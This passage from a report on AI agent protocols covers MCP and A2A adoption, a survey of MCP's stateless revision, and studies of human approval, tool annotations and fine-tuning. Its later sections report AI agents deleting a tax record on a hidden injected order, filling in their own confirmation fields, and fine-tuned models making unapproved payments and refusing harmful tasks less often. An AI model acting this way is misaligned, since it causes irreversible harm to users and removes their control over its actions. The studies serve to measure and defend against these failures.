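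Suppose the pump maker's agent needs to know how many bearings are left in the warehouse. The agent accesses the stock database through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents. The agent's scaffold contains an MCP client, which exchanges messages with the server.

The client can start with a discovery request, and the server replies with the protocol versions and features it supports. The client then requests the list of tools, which describes what each tool does and what input it needs. Since July 2026, the server has also included how long the list stays valid, so the client can keep a copy.

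The scaffold adds these descriptions to the model's input. To check the stock, the model writes a tool's name and a part number, and the client turns them into a properly formed request. Model Context Protocol (2026) published a sample request with its latest version. The request calls a tool named "search" with the input "otters", and includes the protocol version and the client program's name. The tool's name also appears in the request's headers, the lines before its contents, so a company's gateway can allow or block the call without reading the contents.

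The server looks up the number and returns it, and the scaffold passes it to the model. Some tools need an answer from the user before they can finish. Supabase, a database company, plans to have its tools prompt the user before creating a project that costs money or running a query that would delete data. In these cases, the server replies that it needs input, and the client repeats the original call with the user's answers attached.

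### One delegated task over A2A

The warehouse is nearly empty, and the pump maker needs 400 bearings by Friday. MCP suits a tool with a known input and output, such as a database lookup. This job calls for A2A because a supplier may have to search several depots or suggest a substitute.

The purchasing agent fetches the supplier agent's card from a standard address on the supplier's website. The card describes the agent's skills, often with example requests, and lists its connection methods in order of preference. The purchasing agent picks the first method it can use and sends a message saying what it needs, perhaps with a drawing attached.

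The supplier's agent can answer a simple question directly. For anything longer, it opens a task with its own number and a state that both sides can follow. According to Ghumare, a task is submitted or working while active, can pause until the buyer supplies information or authorisation, and ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The purchasing agent can check the state periodically, keep a connection open for updates, or leave an address where the supplier's agent can notify it. If the right bearing is out of stock, the supplier's agent can pause the task and propose a different one. When the work is done, it returns an artifact, A2A's term for a result such as a written quote.

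Version 1.0 of A2A enforces the order of these steps more strictly than the previous version did. If an agent reports progress before it has opened a task, the software returns an error. Email's designers preferred programs that tolerated small mistakes, but with A2A, someone who breaks the message code while modifying an agent will probably find out on the first test.

### What the adoption figures count

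Programmers usually handle Model Context Protocol (MCP) messages with a software development kit (SDK), a package of ready-made code for a particular programming language. The MCP project reported in July 2026 that its main SDKs had close to half a billion downloads a month, and that the Python and TypeScript versions had each passed a billion in total.

Those download numbers reflect automated activity more than how many people use MCP. A company's build system may download the same package every time it rebuilds a program, so one firm can account for thousands of downloads. The numbers still show that a great deal of software includes the same MCP code, which makes it likely that a modified agent will include it too.

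The official MCP registry, a public list of servers, held 49,562 records on 24 October 2026, according to *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). About 31,000 of them were current and gave a fixed internet address that a client could try. But one publisher can register many servers. A random sample of 1,000 addresses came from only 685 domains, and 110 of them shared a single hosting platform. The registry also leaves out servers that companies keep private, so its record count is a poor guide to the total and could be too high or too low.

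Counts of tool calls are closer to actual use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that by August 2026, ChatGPT users were generating 98 times as many MCP calls as in January. Without the January figure, which may have been small, this doesn't show how heavily they use MCP. Resend, an email service for developers, passed a million MCP calls in a month. But one request can produce many calls. To help a user prepare for a meeting, ChatGPT may check a calendar, then search email, Slack and Google Drive.

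Honeycomb, which sells tools for monitoring software, reported for the July release that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service each month. This figure is more useful because it compares agents with other users, but Honeycomb's customers are mostly programmers, who tend to adopt new tools early.

The evidence for A2A's adoption is mostly about how many organisations support it. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that the number grew from more than 50 to more than 150 in the protocol's first year. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built A2A into their cloud platforms. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (August 2026) still puts the number of organisations at just over 150. It adds that ServiceNow, Salesforce, Atlassian and SAP use A2A to connect their products, and that the protocol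 runs in supply chains and financial services. Neither announcement gives the number of tasks agents delegate through A2A, so "support" could mean anything from a logo on a web page to thousands of orders a day.

The case that people would miss MCP is therefore much stronger than the case that they would miss A2A. A2A has no obvious rival of similar size outside China, and the cloud platforms give it a good chance of becoming the default. But a firm whose agents only use tools loses nothing by ignoring A2A.

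### Why competitors share a foundation

In December 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. Anthropic contributed MCP, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a simple format for telling agents how to work on a particular software project. Google had given A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and in August 2026 A2A joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* reports that the Agentic AI Foundation has grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250.

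The Agentic AI Foundation lists Amazon's cloud division, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its top-tier members, although they compete to sell AI models. Katz and Shapiro expected firms with large networks to resist compatibility, but no company had a dominant network of agents when these protocols appeared. A database company that builds one MCP server makes its data available to every model that supports MCP, which makes all those models more useful.

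Because MCP has shared ownership, no single member can close it to outsiders the way Google closed the chat service it controlled. But a member could still split the standard by dropping support from its own products or forking the specification.

### Rivals and complements

Most of the dozen agent protocols that people often list as competitors do different jobs. Three of them share the abbreviation ACP, which adds to the confusion.

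| Protocol | What it is for | Relation to MCP and A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) | Messages between agents | Was a rival of A2A, merged into it |
| Agent Client Protocol (ACP) | Connecting code editors to coding agents | Different job |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | Purchases made by agents | Different job, rival of UCP |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Checkout | Can run inside A2A messages |
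| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Proof that the buyer authorised a payment | Works with A2A and UCP |
| Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) | Finding tools and agents | Complements both |
| AGNTCY | Infrastructure for finding and connecting agents | Mostly a complement |
| Agent Network Protocol (ANP) | A decentralised network of agents | Overlaps with A2A |

The clearest case of direct competition ended quickly. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol did much the same job as Google's A2A, and IBM merged it into A2A in August 2025, four months after Google published A2A. The Unix manufacturers took far longer to settle their differences, but they had customers and products to protect, while hardly anyone in 2025 had much to lose by switching agent protocols.

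AGNTCY, which began at Cisco, also moved closer to A2A. Luca Muscariello, a Cisco engineer who helped start AGNTCY, called A2A "the syntactic layer" in the Linux Foundation's announcement and expected people to build richer ways of sharing meaning on top of it. ANP still aims for a more decentralised arrangement. BestHub's *Why 2026 Is the Year of AI Agent Explosion*, a developer article, calls ANP a mature protocol, along with MCP and A2A, but this isn't strong evidence of use because the article calls all four of its subjects mature.

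The commerce protocols show how such layers fit together. In *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, Jones and Blount (2026) describe an agent buying an ingredient that a restaurant urgently needs. The agent uses MCP to read the restaurant's inventory and A2A to negotiate with suppliers' agents. UCP then sets out the details of the checkout, and AP2 carries proof that someone authorised the purchase. The layers overlap somewhat, since a company can also offer a simple A2A skill as an MCP tool.

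UCP and AP2 connect to A2A through extensions, which add rules for a particular purpose without changing the core protocol. An agent lists its extensions on its card and can mark one as required, in which case partners that don't support it can't proceed. Suppliers can already use this to require more than correct formatting from partners.

An agent can usually use only the tools that a programmer has connected to it. ARD lets it find more tools, as well as other agents. A company publishes a catalogue of its tools and agents on its own website, and search services index the catalogues. The agent then uses MCP or A2A to connect to what it finds. Microsoft is developing ARD with ten other companies, including Google, Nvidia and Salesforce. GitHub already has a finder that lets its coding assistant look up MCP servers during a task.

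But famous supporters don't guarantee use. API Evangelist's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* describes ARD as a draft specification from May 2026, not backed by any foundation. By July, only nine companies had published a catalogue, according to API Evangelist's *The ARD Standard* (2026). Seven of the nine had no part in writing the specification, and none fully followed it. Two made mistakes because its documentation was out of date.

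### China's separate standard

China has published a standard for how agents connect, GB/Z 185-2026, which covers the work of both MCP and A2A. Its seven parts deal with the overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, descriptions of what agents can do, discovery, interaction and tool use. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains that MCP and A2A had not produced a consensus and did not fully meet the industry's needs.

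The Chinese standard and A2A differ most in how they handle identity. Under the Chinese standard, a registration service verifies an agent, then gives it a unique code and credentials, which the service can later suspend or revoke. Two agents must authenticate each other before they interact. A2A leaves card signatures optional and has no central registry. Zhao (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布*, a Xinhua news report, also mentions tracing throughout the process and the more ordinary aim of letting companies reuse standard components.

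The standard is guidance, not a legal requirement. Science and Technology Daily's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (2026) calls its parts "guiding technical documents" and names Huawei and Tsinghua University among the organisations that wrote them. CCTV News' *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) reported that authorities had issued just over 2,000 identity codes by July. That is a small number, but the standard had been published only weeks earlier. The report also said that promoters planned Russian and Arabic translations and a campaign in Southeast Asia.

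Chinese companies are also building on the international protocols. Huawei has developed A2A-T, a version of A2A for telecommunications networks, and announced that it would publish the supporting software (TelecomLead, *Huawei to Open Source A2A-T Agent-to-Agent Protocol at MWC 2026*, February). A draft led by China Telecom and submitted to the IETF in 2026 adds gateways that help agents find each other, but still uses A2A for communication between agents and MCP for access to outside resources.

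A complete split therefore looks avoidable for now. A Chinese firm could register its agents for identity codes and keep using MCP for most of its tools. If the government or large state customers required the whole standard, more firms would deal mainly with others that used it and would lose less by dropping MCP and A2A. Exporters would probably support both or pay for an adapter.

### Moving instructions between agents

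In the open letter Interoperable Context (2026), last updated on 7 December, OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and the software company Notion say they want people to be able to carry their "context" from one agent to another. Context includes a user's documents, working habits and instructions. A team could then try a new coding agent without explaining its software project again.

The four companies intend to build on MCP, AGENTS.md and two other existing formats, and to develop new standards where none exist. So far they have given no specification or deadline. Neither Anthropic, which created MCP, nor Google is among them. The letter also allows providers to keep conversation histories and memories private, which may be what users would miss most if they switched agents after a year.

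If the plan works, it will make modified agents more attractive. The pump maker could replace a commercial agent with its own fine-tuned model and keep its existing instructions and documents. But the new model would have to read the common formats, so easier switching would give agents' owners another reason to stay with shared standards.

### What happened when MCP changed

On 28 July 2026, MCP's maintainers released a version that was incompatible with all earlier ones. Every server's owner had to choose whether to adopt it, which made the release an unusually good test of how firmly users stick with the protocol.

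Under the old design, a client and server opened each session with an exchange called a handshake, and later requests relied on what the server had stored about that session. A large service runs on many machines, so it had to send each client back to the same machine or share the stored information among all of them. McCaffrey (2026) explains in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* that this made large deployments complicated to run. The new version is stateless, so each request contains everything the server needs and any machine can answer it. It has no handshake, so a client that supports only the new version can't connect to a server that supports only the old one.

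To measure the change, Wang and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 of the registry's roughly 31,000 eligible addresses. They contacted each address on 24 October and again on 24 November, each time sending one discovery request in the new format and one handshake in the old format. They did not log in or use any tools.

| Response | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Old protocol only | 499 | 400 |
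| Both | 98 | 123 |
| New protocol only | 29 | 26 |
| Login required | 292 | 275 |
| Unreachable | 40 | 119 |
| Other | 42 | 57 |

Among endpoints whose protocol was observable, the share that showed only the old protocol fell from 79.7% to 72.9%. Part of this fall came from the failure of one hosting company's secure connections in November, not from upgrading. The failure removed 46 old-protocol endpoints from the count. Without that company, the October share would have been 78.1%.

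Of the 422 endpoints that showed only the old protocol in October and were still observable in November, 27 (6.4%) had added the new one, and all 27 kept the old one. Sixteen of the 27 belonged to a single domain, so one operator may have made most of the changes with one decision, much as Cloudflare did with congestion control. Seventeen had required a login for the new-format request in October and may already have supported the new protocol then. Among the 386 endpoints that had not refused that request, only 10 added the new protocol.

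The table implies that in November, a client with only the old protocol could have connected to 523 of the 549 observable endpoints (95%), and a client with only the new protocol could have connected to 149 (27%). A client that supported both could have connected to all of them. Wang and colleagues therefore advise clients that need to reach many servers to keep the old handshake.

That advice also explains why the old protocol persists. Server owners lose no users by not upgrading as long as clients keep the handshake, and clients have to keep it because so many servers haven't upgraded. IPv4 survives in much the same way, except that supporting it alongside IPv6 takes scarce addresses, while supporting two versions of MCP takes only extra code. MCP's rules also sustain the arrangement. They allow servers to support both versions, set no date for retiring old ones, and require any feature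 the maintainers mark for removal to keep working for at least twelve months.

Even older versions are common. Of the 523 endpoints that accepted a handshake in November, 103 answered with a version from March 2025 and 17 with the original version from November 2024.

The survey covers only public servers that respond without a login, and company systems may have upgraded faster or slower. It also counts a hobbyist's abandoned server the same as one that handles a million calls a month. Cloudflare and Amazon supported the new version from the start, so the new version's share of traffic could be much higher than its share of endpoints. Because many entries have the same operator, the plausible range for the share of servers that supported only the old version in November is wide, from 59% to 82%. Two dates a month apart can't show whether adoption is speeding up. An earlier survey by Veerendra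 Kumar Sunkavalli found the new version on only 3 of 188 servers in August, but more than half of the later survey's entries didn't exist at the time.

Even so, the revision suggests that users are tied quite firmly to MCP but not to any particular version of it. Owners who ignored the update could still connect with almost everyone. A modified agent built in 2025 and never updated would likewise be able to connect to almost all servers, except those that have dropped the handshake, which were 5% of the observable ones in November.

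A2A went through a similar change in March 2026, when version 1.0 renamed parts of the format that every agent had to read. For example, "working" became "TASK_STATE_WORKING". Ghumare notes that the JavaScript SDK took four months to catch up. Both the JavaScript and Python SDKs included a mode for the old format, so developers could upgrade and still work with partners who hadn't.

### Can a young protocol escape its early mistakes?

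Arthur's warning that the winning technology may not be the best one also applies to agent protocols. A commentary on hungyichen.pages.dev makes the same point about MCP's early lead, but adds that such a lead lasts only if the protocol keeps adapting to new demands.

MCP's sessions suited a program on a developer's own computer but caused problems when companies ran the same servers for thousands of users. The maintainers replaced sessions 20 months after the protocol's launch. By then the old design had spread so widely that most public servers still used nothing else three months later. To switch, advertising technology companies had to rebuild their agent servers, according to PPC Land, a trade publication.

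But the maintainers replaced the design without splitting the protocol. Early users could keep the old design, while the companies that suffered most from it could switch immediately. The old version may stay in use for years, as old versions of software usually do, but that is a much smaller problem than a standard that nobody can improve.

Security fixes are harder because they often require changes at both ends of a connection. The July revision closed a weakness that let an attacker confuse a client about which login service it was using. The fix works only if the login service identifies itself and the client checks that identity, so a company that upgrades its client still has to wait for login services to upgrade too.

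The session problem also cost large companies money, which gave them a reason to change the protocol that other flaws may not. They ran the servers, paid for the extra complexity and had engineers among the maintainers. When a modified client answers a confirmation request without asking its user, the server's owner may lose nothing. Early convergence is more likely to preserve that kind of weakness, because the companies best placed to change the protocol have less reason to try.

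## Have safety rules spread along with the agent protocols?

Developers have adopted MCP's message format far more widely than the precautions its specification recommends. In the largest study of applications that connect to MCP servers, only 37.2% had a step for a person to approve a tool call before it runs.

### How many applications ask first

Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined the code of 1,723 open-source applications. They ran 46 searches on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 6,994 candidates after excluding very small projects and those with fewer than ten stars (users' bookmarks). Many candidates were servers, guides or unrelated software, so they had GPT-5 sort them by reading each project's introduction and most relevant files. The model correctly sorted 65 of 68 projects that two of the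 researchers had sorted by hand. They also checked 30 of the projects it had labelled as applications, and 29 were.

The researchers then read 50 applications closely to decide what to look for, and a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, classified the rest. The model answered "unsure" at least once for 529 applications, and the researchers resolved most of these by hand. In a final check of 30 applications, 96.5% of the model's definite answers were correct.

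| Feature | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| Uses an official MCP SDK | 81.1% |
| Logs tool activity | 90.8% |
| Lets the user switch servers or tools on and off | 77.2% |
| Asks a person before a tool runs | 37.2% |

The SDK figure understates how many applications follow the protocol. The other 18.9% write their own code for MCP messages, but they still have to use the standard format or servers can't process them. ChatMCP, one of these, opens a dialog that the user must accept before a tool runs. NextChat uses the official SDK but passes the model's request straight to the tool and only keeps a log. An application can therefore use the standard code for messages without taking its safety practices from the same source.

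Logs and switches are probably common because they help the people who build and run the application. Logs help developers find faults, and switches let them turn off unwanted tools. Neither prevents an individual mistake, since a purchasing tool that is switched on can still order 40,000 bearings instead of 400. In 40% of the applications, the user had logs and switches but no approval step. In another 20%, the user had neither a switch nor an approval step.

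About 31% of these applications may not need to ask for approval, because they were tools for testing AI systems or for passing messages between other programs. The rest were assistants that people use directly. Even if every approval step belonged to one of these assistants, only about 54% of them would have one. The study also counts every assistant equally, regardless of how many users it has.

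### A recommendation that reads like a rule

Majeed and colleagues write that MCP specifies no approval step before a tool runs. MCP doesn't require one, but they leave out its recommendation that a human be able to deny tool calls. That recommendation was already in Model Context Protocol (2025), the revision in force when they finished collecting applications. The current version also recommends that applications show users confirmation prompts.

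The specification's sentence about user consent is also a recommendation, although it sounds stricter. Model Context Protocol (2024), the first version, stated that hosts (the applications) "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", and the sentence is still in the specification. But the current overview by Model Context Protocol explains that words such as "must" are binding only in capitals, and this one is in lower case. The overview adds that MCP "cannot enforce" its safety principles and that developers SHOULD build consent into their applications.

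The July 2026 revision made other rules binding, such as the new check on login services, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the advice on human approval. Making that advice binding might not have achieved much, because a server can't detect whether a person approved a tool call.

### Correct formats and missing warnings

MCP servers allow the same comparison for individual tools. Every tool must have a name and a definition of the input it accepts. Its developer can also add labels, called annotations, that indicate, for example, whether the tool only reads data or might destroy it.

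Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, randomly sampled 400 registered servers that run on the user's own computer and come from npm, a collection of JavaScript software. Only 195 started and completed the handshake. They offered 2,766 tools, none of which had a serious fault in its input definition, but 58.8% had no annotations.

The score is perfect partly because Afsar could inspect tools only on servers that worked. But a server can complete the handshake and still offer badly defined tools, and none of these did. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports a similar gap in another collection, where all 1,856 tools had the required fields but only 325 had annotations.

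Servers that run on the internet may annotate their tools more often than the servers Afsar tested. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 98,291 tools on internet servers and found that annotations were widely used but gave only coarse hints. The type of server Afsar tested made up 30.7% of the registry in August and was losing share. The rate of missing annotations across MCP as a whole may therefore be lower than Afsar's figure.

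Tool annotations are weak protection because a dishonest developer can label a destructive tool as safe. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires clients to distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted server.

### Tools that change after a user approves them

A user who approves a tool may later be using a different one. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of servers in the MCP registry as of August 2026. Of 21,643 servers, 8,900 had published more than one version. Among these, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or internet address, and 40.6% had made at least one of what Kraishan calls silent changes, in which the server's identifiers stay the same while its description or destination changes. The 8,900 also included 370 servers (4.2%) that had moved to a different host under the same name, and MCP does not notify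 users who have already installed a server when this happens.

Most of these changes are probably harmless. Kraishan counts any rewritten description as a silent change, even a corrected typo, and regards most of the moves to new hosts as routine. The census also doesn't show server owners breaking a rule, because the registry gives them no way to announce that a tool now behaves differently. None of its 72,606 version records includes tool definitions, so nobody could learn from the registry that a tool that used to list files had begun deleting them.

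This weakens human approval even in applications that provide it. Many let users choose to always allow a tool, and that permission can remain in effect after the tool changes. The agent can keep calling the changed tool as long as the message format stays the same.

### What the makers of popular agents document

Of the 30 finished agent products in the AI Agent Index, 20 supported MCP at the end of 2025, and six, all business platforms, supported A2A. By comparison, nine had a documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AIs, and seven published stable identifiers.

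Low uptake of a feature seems to depend more on whether companies lose business by leaving it out than on whether it is about safety. In these figures, stable identifiers, a safety feature, were slightly more common than A2A, a connection feature. Companies whose agents only use tools lose nothing by leaving out A2A, and companies may lose nothing by leaving out disclosure either.

Staufer and colleagues recorded what companies had published and did not test the agents. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments when invited to correct their entries. Companies have more reason to advertise MCP support, which attracts customers, than to describe how their agents introduce themselves. Some of the gap between 20 and nine could therefore reflect what companies choose to publish.

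### Are the unprotected tools just low-risk?

Missing documentation can't explain the results for MCP applications, because those researchers read the code. But developers might have left out approval requests where a mistake would hardly matter. For example, an application that asked permission every time it looked up train times would be a nuisance. Some companies do adjust approval to the risk. Staufer and colleagues found four browser agents that ask only before steps such as logging in or paying.

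Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *When Neither Side Confirms* by counting only destructive tools, which can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run any command. From a sample of 1,000 server projects, they estimate that 90% of destructive tools (plausible range 82% to 95%) run without any confirmation by the server. Most of the rest accept a confirmation that the model can supply itself.

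Most applications did not make up for this. Of 41 popular open-source programs, 32 had no approval step by default. These were 16 of the 25 applications and all 16 toolkits for building agents. Labelling a tool as destructive changed nothing in 39 of the 41 programs, so low risk is a poor explanation for most of the missing approvals.

Some developers of servers and client applications expect the other side to ask the user before a destructive action. The developers of one server for QGIS, a mapping program, turned its confirmation off by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". One database server asks the user before deleting a database, but deletes it anyway if the application can't pass on the question. Several popular applications neither pass on such questions nor ask their own.

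Yao and colleagues also asked agents to list some notes and delete an old draft, and hid in the list an order to delete a tax record. Four of five low-cost models deleted the record in 479 of 960 runs, while the fifth never did. On a server that required a "confirm" setting, the models often filled it in themselves.

Commercial products appear to have stronger safeguards. The researchers estimate that 60.7% of the possible pairings of a destructive tool with one of the 25 applications involve no enforced approval. Adding seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowered the figure to 47.5%, which implies that almost all of the seven ask for approval or refuse to run the tool. The researchers relied on documentation, not code, for those seven. If the documentation is accurate, many users have more protection than a simple count of applications suggests.

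Modified agents are probably less likely to require approval, because people often build them with toolkits that leave it switched off. Twelve of the 16 toolkits offer an approval option or a place to add a check, but the developer has to set it up. The toolkits let agents connect without an approval step, whereas standard TCP software comes with congestion control.

### Why servers don't insist

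A server could refuse to run a destructive tool until a person confirms. Yao and colleagues calculated what this and two other changes would do.

| Default behaviour | Destructive calls with no approval | Destructive calls refused | Harmless calls that need approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Applications pass on every server's question | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Applications ask unless a tool's label marks it as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
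| Servers refuse unless a person confirms | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

The percentages refer to pairings of tools with the 25 applications, not to actual calls. If servers required user confirmation, they would refuse 71% of the pairings, mainly because most applications can't relay the request to the user. Servers would also refuse some calls that users had already approved in the application, because the server can't see that approval. Compatibility pressure therefore works against this safety rule, since a server owner who adopted it alone would turn away many users it could keep by running the tool without asking.

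A developer could add an approval prompt to an application without losing any connections. If applications asked about every tool not labelled safe, unapproved pairings would fall to 5.4%. The real figure would probably be higher, because the automated search missed many destructive tools, some of which have misleading labels. Users would also have to approve most harmless calls, and might soon click "yes" without reading. A developer who worries about losing users to a less annoying rival has a reason to leave the prompts out.

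### Is MCP simply too young?

Safety practices might still catch up. MCP was only about 18 months old when Majeed and colleagues finished their searches, and all of these studies are snapshots. But the advice to get a user's consent dates from the protocol's launch, and four-fifths of the applications adopted an official SDK in the same period. The risk has also grown. Majeed and colleagues cite a study by Stein in which tools that change something, rather than only read it, rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

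Following the same applications for several years would show whether approval spreads more slowly or stays rare. The July 2026 revision allows a quicker comparison. It requires every request to include the protocol version but only recommends including the name of the client program. Both rules took effect on the same day, apply to the same message and take almost no work to follow. If many clients sent the version but left out the name, neither the newness of the rule nor differences in risk would explain the gap. Researchers would have to look at clients with hand-written message code, because an official SDK may fill in both.

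A client's name offers little protection, though, so an experiment with user approval itself would be more convincing. A company that runs many servers could pick some at random and have them refuse destructive calls from applications that can't pass a question to the user. If applications lack this feature because their partners don't press for it, those that rely on the chosen servers should add it sooner than others.

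### Safety features that partners did require

Logging in is the clearest case of a precaution that spread where partners demanded it. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) points out that MCP had no login method until March 2025 and that using one is still optional. It cites a search by the security company Knostic that found more than 1,800 servers on the public internet without a login. But in the October 2026 survey of 1,000 server addresses, 292 required one. Any agent that uses those 292 servers has to log in, however its owner has modified it.

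This fits the idea that pressure makes the difference, but servers that require a login probably also hold more valuable data. Their owners require logins to protect themselves, and a server can check a login automatically. Human approval usually doesn't protect the server's owner, and the server usually can't check automatically that it was given.

The MCP registry also requires publishers to prove they control a GitHub project or an internet domain before they list a server, according to Errico and colleagues, who work for companies that sell security or MCP services. The registry's earliest version records date from September 2025, so a young platform can make a precaution universal by rejecting everyone who skips it. But the registry doesn't review the server's code, and proof of control didn't prevent the silent changes that Kraishan counted.

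Business customers may have had a similar effect. In the AI Agent Index, five of the 30 agents had no documented compliance with general assurance standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which cover how a company protects its data, while ten had no documented AI safety framework. Companies often ask suppliers for security certificates before signing a contract, which could explain the difference, though Staufer and colleagues did not investigate why. Holding a certificate does not mean that a supplier's agents act safely, for example by asking before they delete files.

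## What do models keep and lose when they are fine-tuned?

Somebody decides whether an agent gets a login or an approval step, but fine-tuning can also change an agent in ways nobody intended, because training on one task alters weights the model uses for others. The pump maker might train its model only to write better orders and find it now garbles tool requests or spends money without asking. If the two problems usually occurred together, the firm could treat complaints about garbled orders as a reason to check the agent's conduct as well.

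### Where the format is kept

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers also train it to use control tokens, which mark things like the end of a user's message. Different models learned different control tokens, and Hugging Face's *Tool Use, Unified* notes that programmers once had to write separate formatting code for each model. Chat models now usually come with a chat template, a small script that turns an ordinary list of messages into the format the model learned.

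Tool requests differ between model families too. NVIDIA lists the forms that its server software has to recognise. For example, many Qwen models write a request as labelled data between two tags, while Llama 4 models write something like a Python list. A model's tendency to use one form is stored in its weights, but fine-tuning doesn't change the server code that reads the requests.

vLLM's *Tool Calling*, the documentation of a free program for running models, shows how the two fit together. The owner starts the server with the right template and parser, the code that extracts tool requests from the model's output. Programs written for OpenAI's interface can then use the model without knowing which family it belongs to.

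A server can also make the model's output follow a schema, which defines the fields a message must have and the type of value in each. At every step, the server rules out any token that would break the schema. If the quantity must be a whole number, the model can't write "about four hundred", however its owner has trained it, but it can still write the wrong number, such as 4,000 instead of 400.

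Model providers have an incentive to offer a familiar interface, because customers can then switch to them without rewriting their software. Open Responses, a shared specification based on one of OpenAI's interfaces, is meant to let programmers write a request once and send it to any provider. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants its API format to become the industry standard* reports that its supporters included Hugging Face, vLLM and Ollama (a program for running models on one's own computer). Google, Anthropic and Meta still had their own interfaces, and the article notes that OpenAI would benefit if they had to adapt to its approach.

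Caution has less support outside the model. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests and to ask before taking risky steps, and these habits are in the weights. A system prompt can repeat the rules, and a scaffold can enforce an approval step, but most open-source MCP applications don't have an approval step.

### Tool use before and after training

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model picks the right tool and fills in the right inputs. *ProCredit* (2026) tested two models on it, with 4 billion and 9 billion weights, before and after training them to carry out tasks in simulated apps. Three training methods changed the models' scores by less than 1 percentage point on single requests and less than 2 points on longer conversations, about as much as scores varied between repeated training runs.

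Fine-tuning can also make a model much worse at using tools. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on about 6,000 examples of office tasks and 15,000 public examples of tool use. On BFCL's standard test requests, its score fell from 88.0 to 31.4. The public examples included hundreds of replies in which an assistant said it lacked the necessary tools, and the model had learned to say the same. On 400 simple requests, it failed to call a tool 374 times, and in 255 of those cases it said it had no access to a tool it had just been given. Removing the examples with such replies from the training data brought the score back to 84.8.

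The owner of such a model might not notice at first, because it still completed over 99% of office tasks like those in its training. But if it started getting requests like those in the benchmark, it would fail at most of them, and the owner would have good reason to find out why.

Fine-tuning can also teach a format. Before training, another small model, Phi-4-mini, scored 0 on the standard requests because the benchmark's parser, the software that extracts tool calls, couldn't find a valid one in any of its answers. The same answers scored 24.7 when Kovalenko and Redchych used a more tolerant parser that also accepted calls written as program code. After fine-tuning, the model scored 74.5 with the original parser. About a third of the improvement therefore came from correcting the format, which a more tolerant parser could have handled without fine-tuning.

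### A model that stopped asking before it paid

The same experiments measured whether models asked before doing something irreversible. The system prompt told them to ask, and the office training examples showed them how. The original Qwen model deleted or sent things without permission 94 times in 498 office tasks, while the first fine-tuned version never did.

Kovalenko and Redchych then gave the models a simulated online shop whose tools they had never seen in training.

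| Qwen model with 4 billion weights | Before training | After, public data as found | After, public data cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, standard requests | 88.0 | 31.4 | 84.8 |
| BFCL, requests from real users | 76.2 | 58.2 | 76.5 |
| BFCL, declines when no tool fits | 88.8 | 95.8 | 75.0 |
| Shop tasks completed correctly | 74% | 79% | 83% |
| Payments, cancellations and refunds without permission (547 tasks) | 7 | 37 | 24 |

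With the cleaned data, the model's tool calls were about as good as before, and it completed more of the shop tasks. But it acted without permission more than three times as often. It had apparently learned to ask before using particular office tools rather than before irreversible actions in general. An owner who looked only at the number of completed tasks would have missed this problem.

Three other small models also took more unapproved actions in the shop, going from 1 to 45, 2 to 6 and 2 to 39. These increases are harder to interpret because the original models were bad at using the tools, and one of them rarely called any, so it had few chances to act without permission.

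Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results, and none made the model both cautious and good at the shop tasks. Adding labels like MCP's annotations to the tool descriptions reduced the Qwen model's unapproved actions only from 24 to 19, which could be chance. Training it on examples of declining when no offered tool fits restored its ability to decline but raised unapproved actions to 64. Training it on pairs of good and bad actions cut unapproved actions to 5, but the model then completed 67% of the shop tasks, compared with 84% for a version given the same amount of extra training without the pairs.

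### Harmless training and harmful requests

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that even training on harmless, commonly used data did so, though less than training on harmful data. They studied chat models, which could at worst write something harmful.

Hahm, Min and colleagues studied the same question in agents in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025). They trained models on ordinary web browsing or programming tasks, then tested them on ordinary and harmful tasks.

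| Model and kind of task | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
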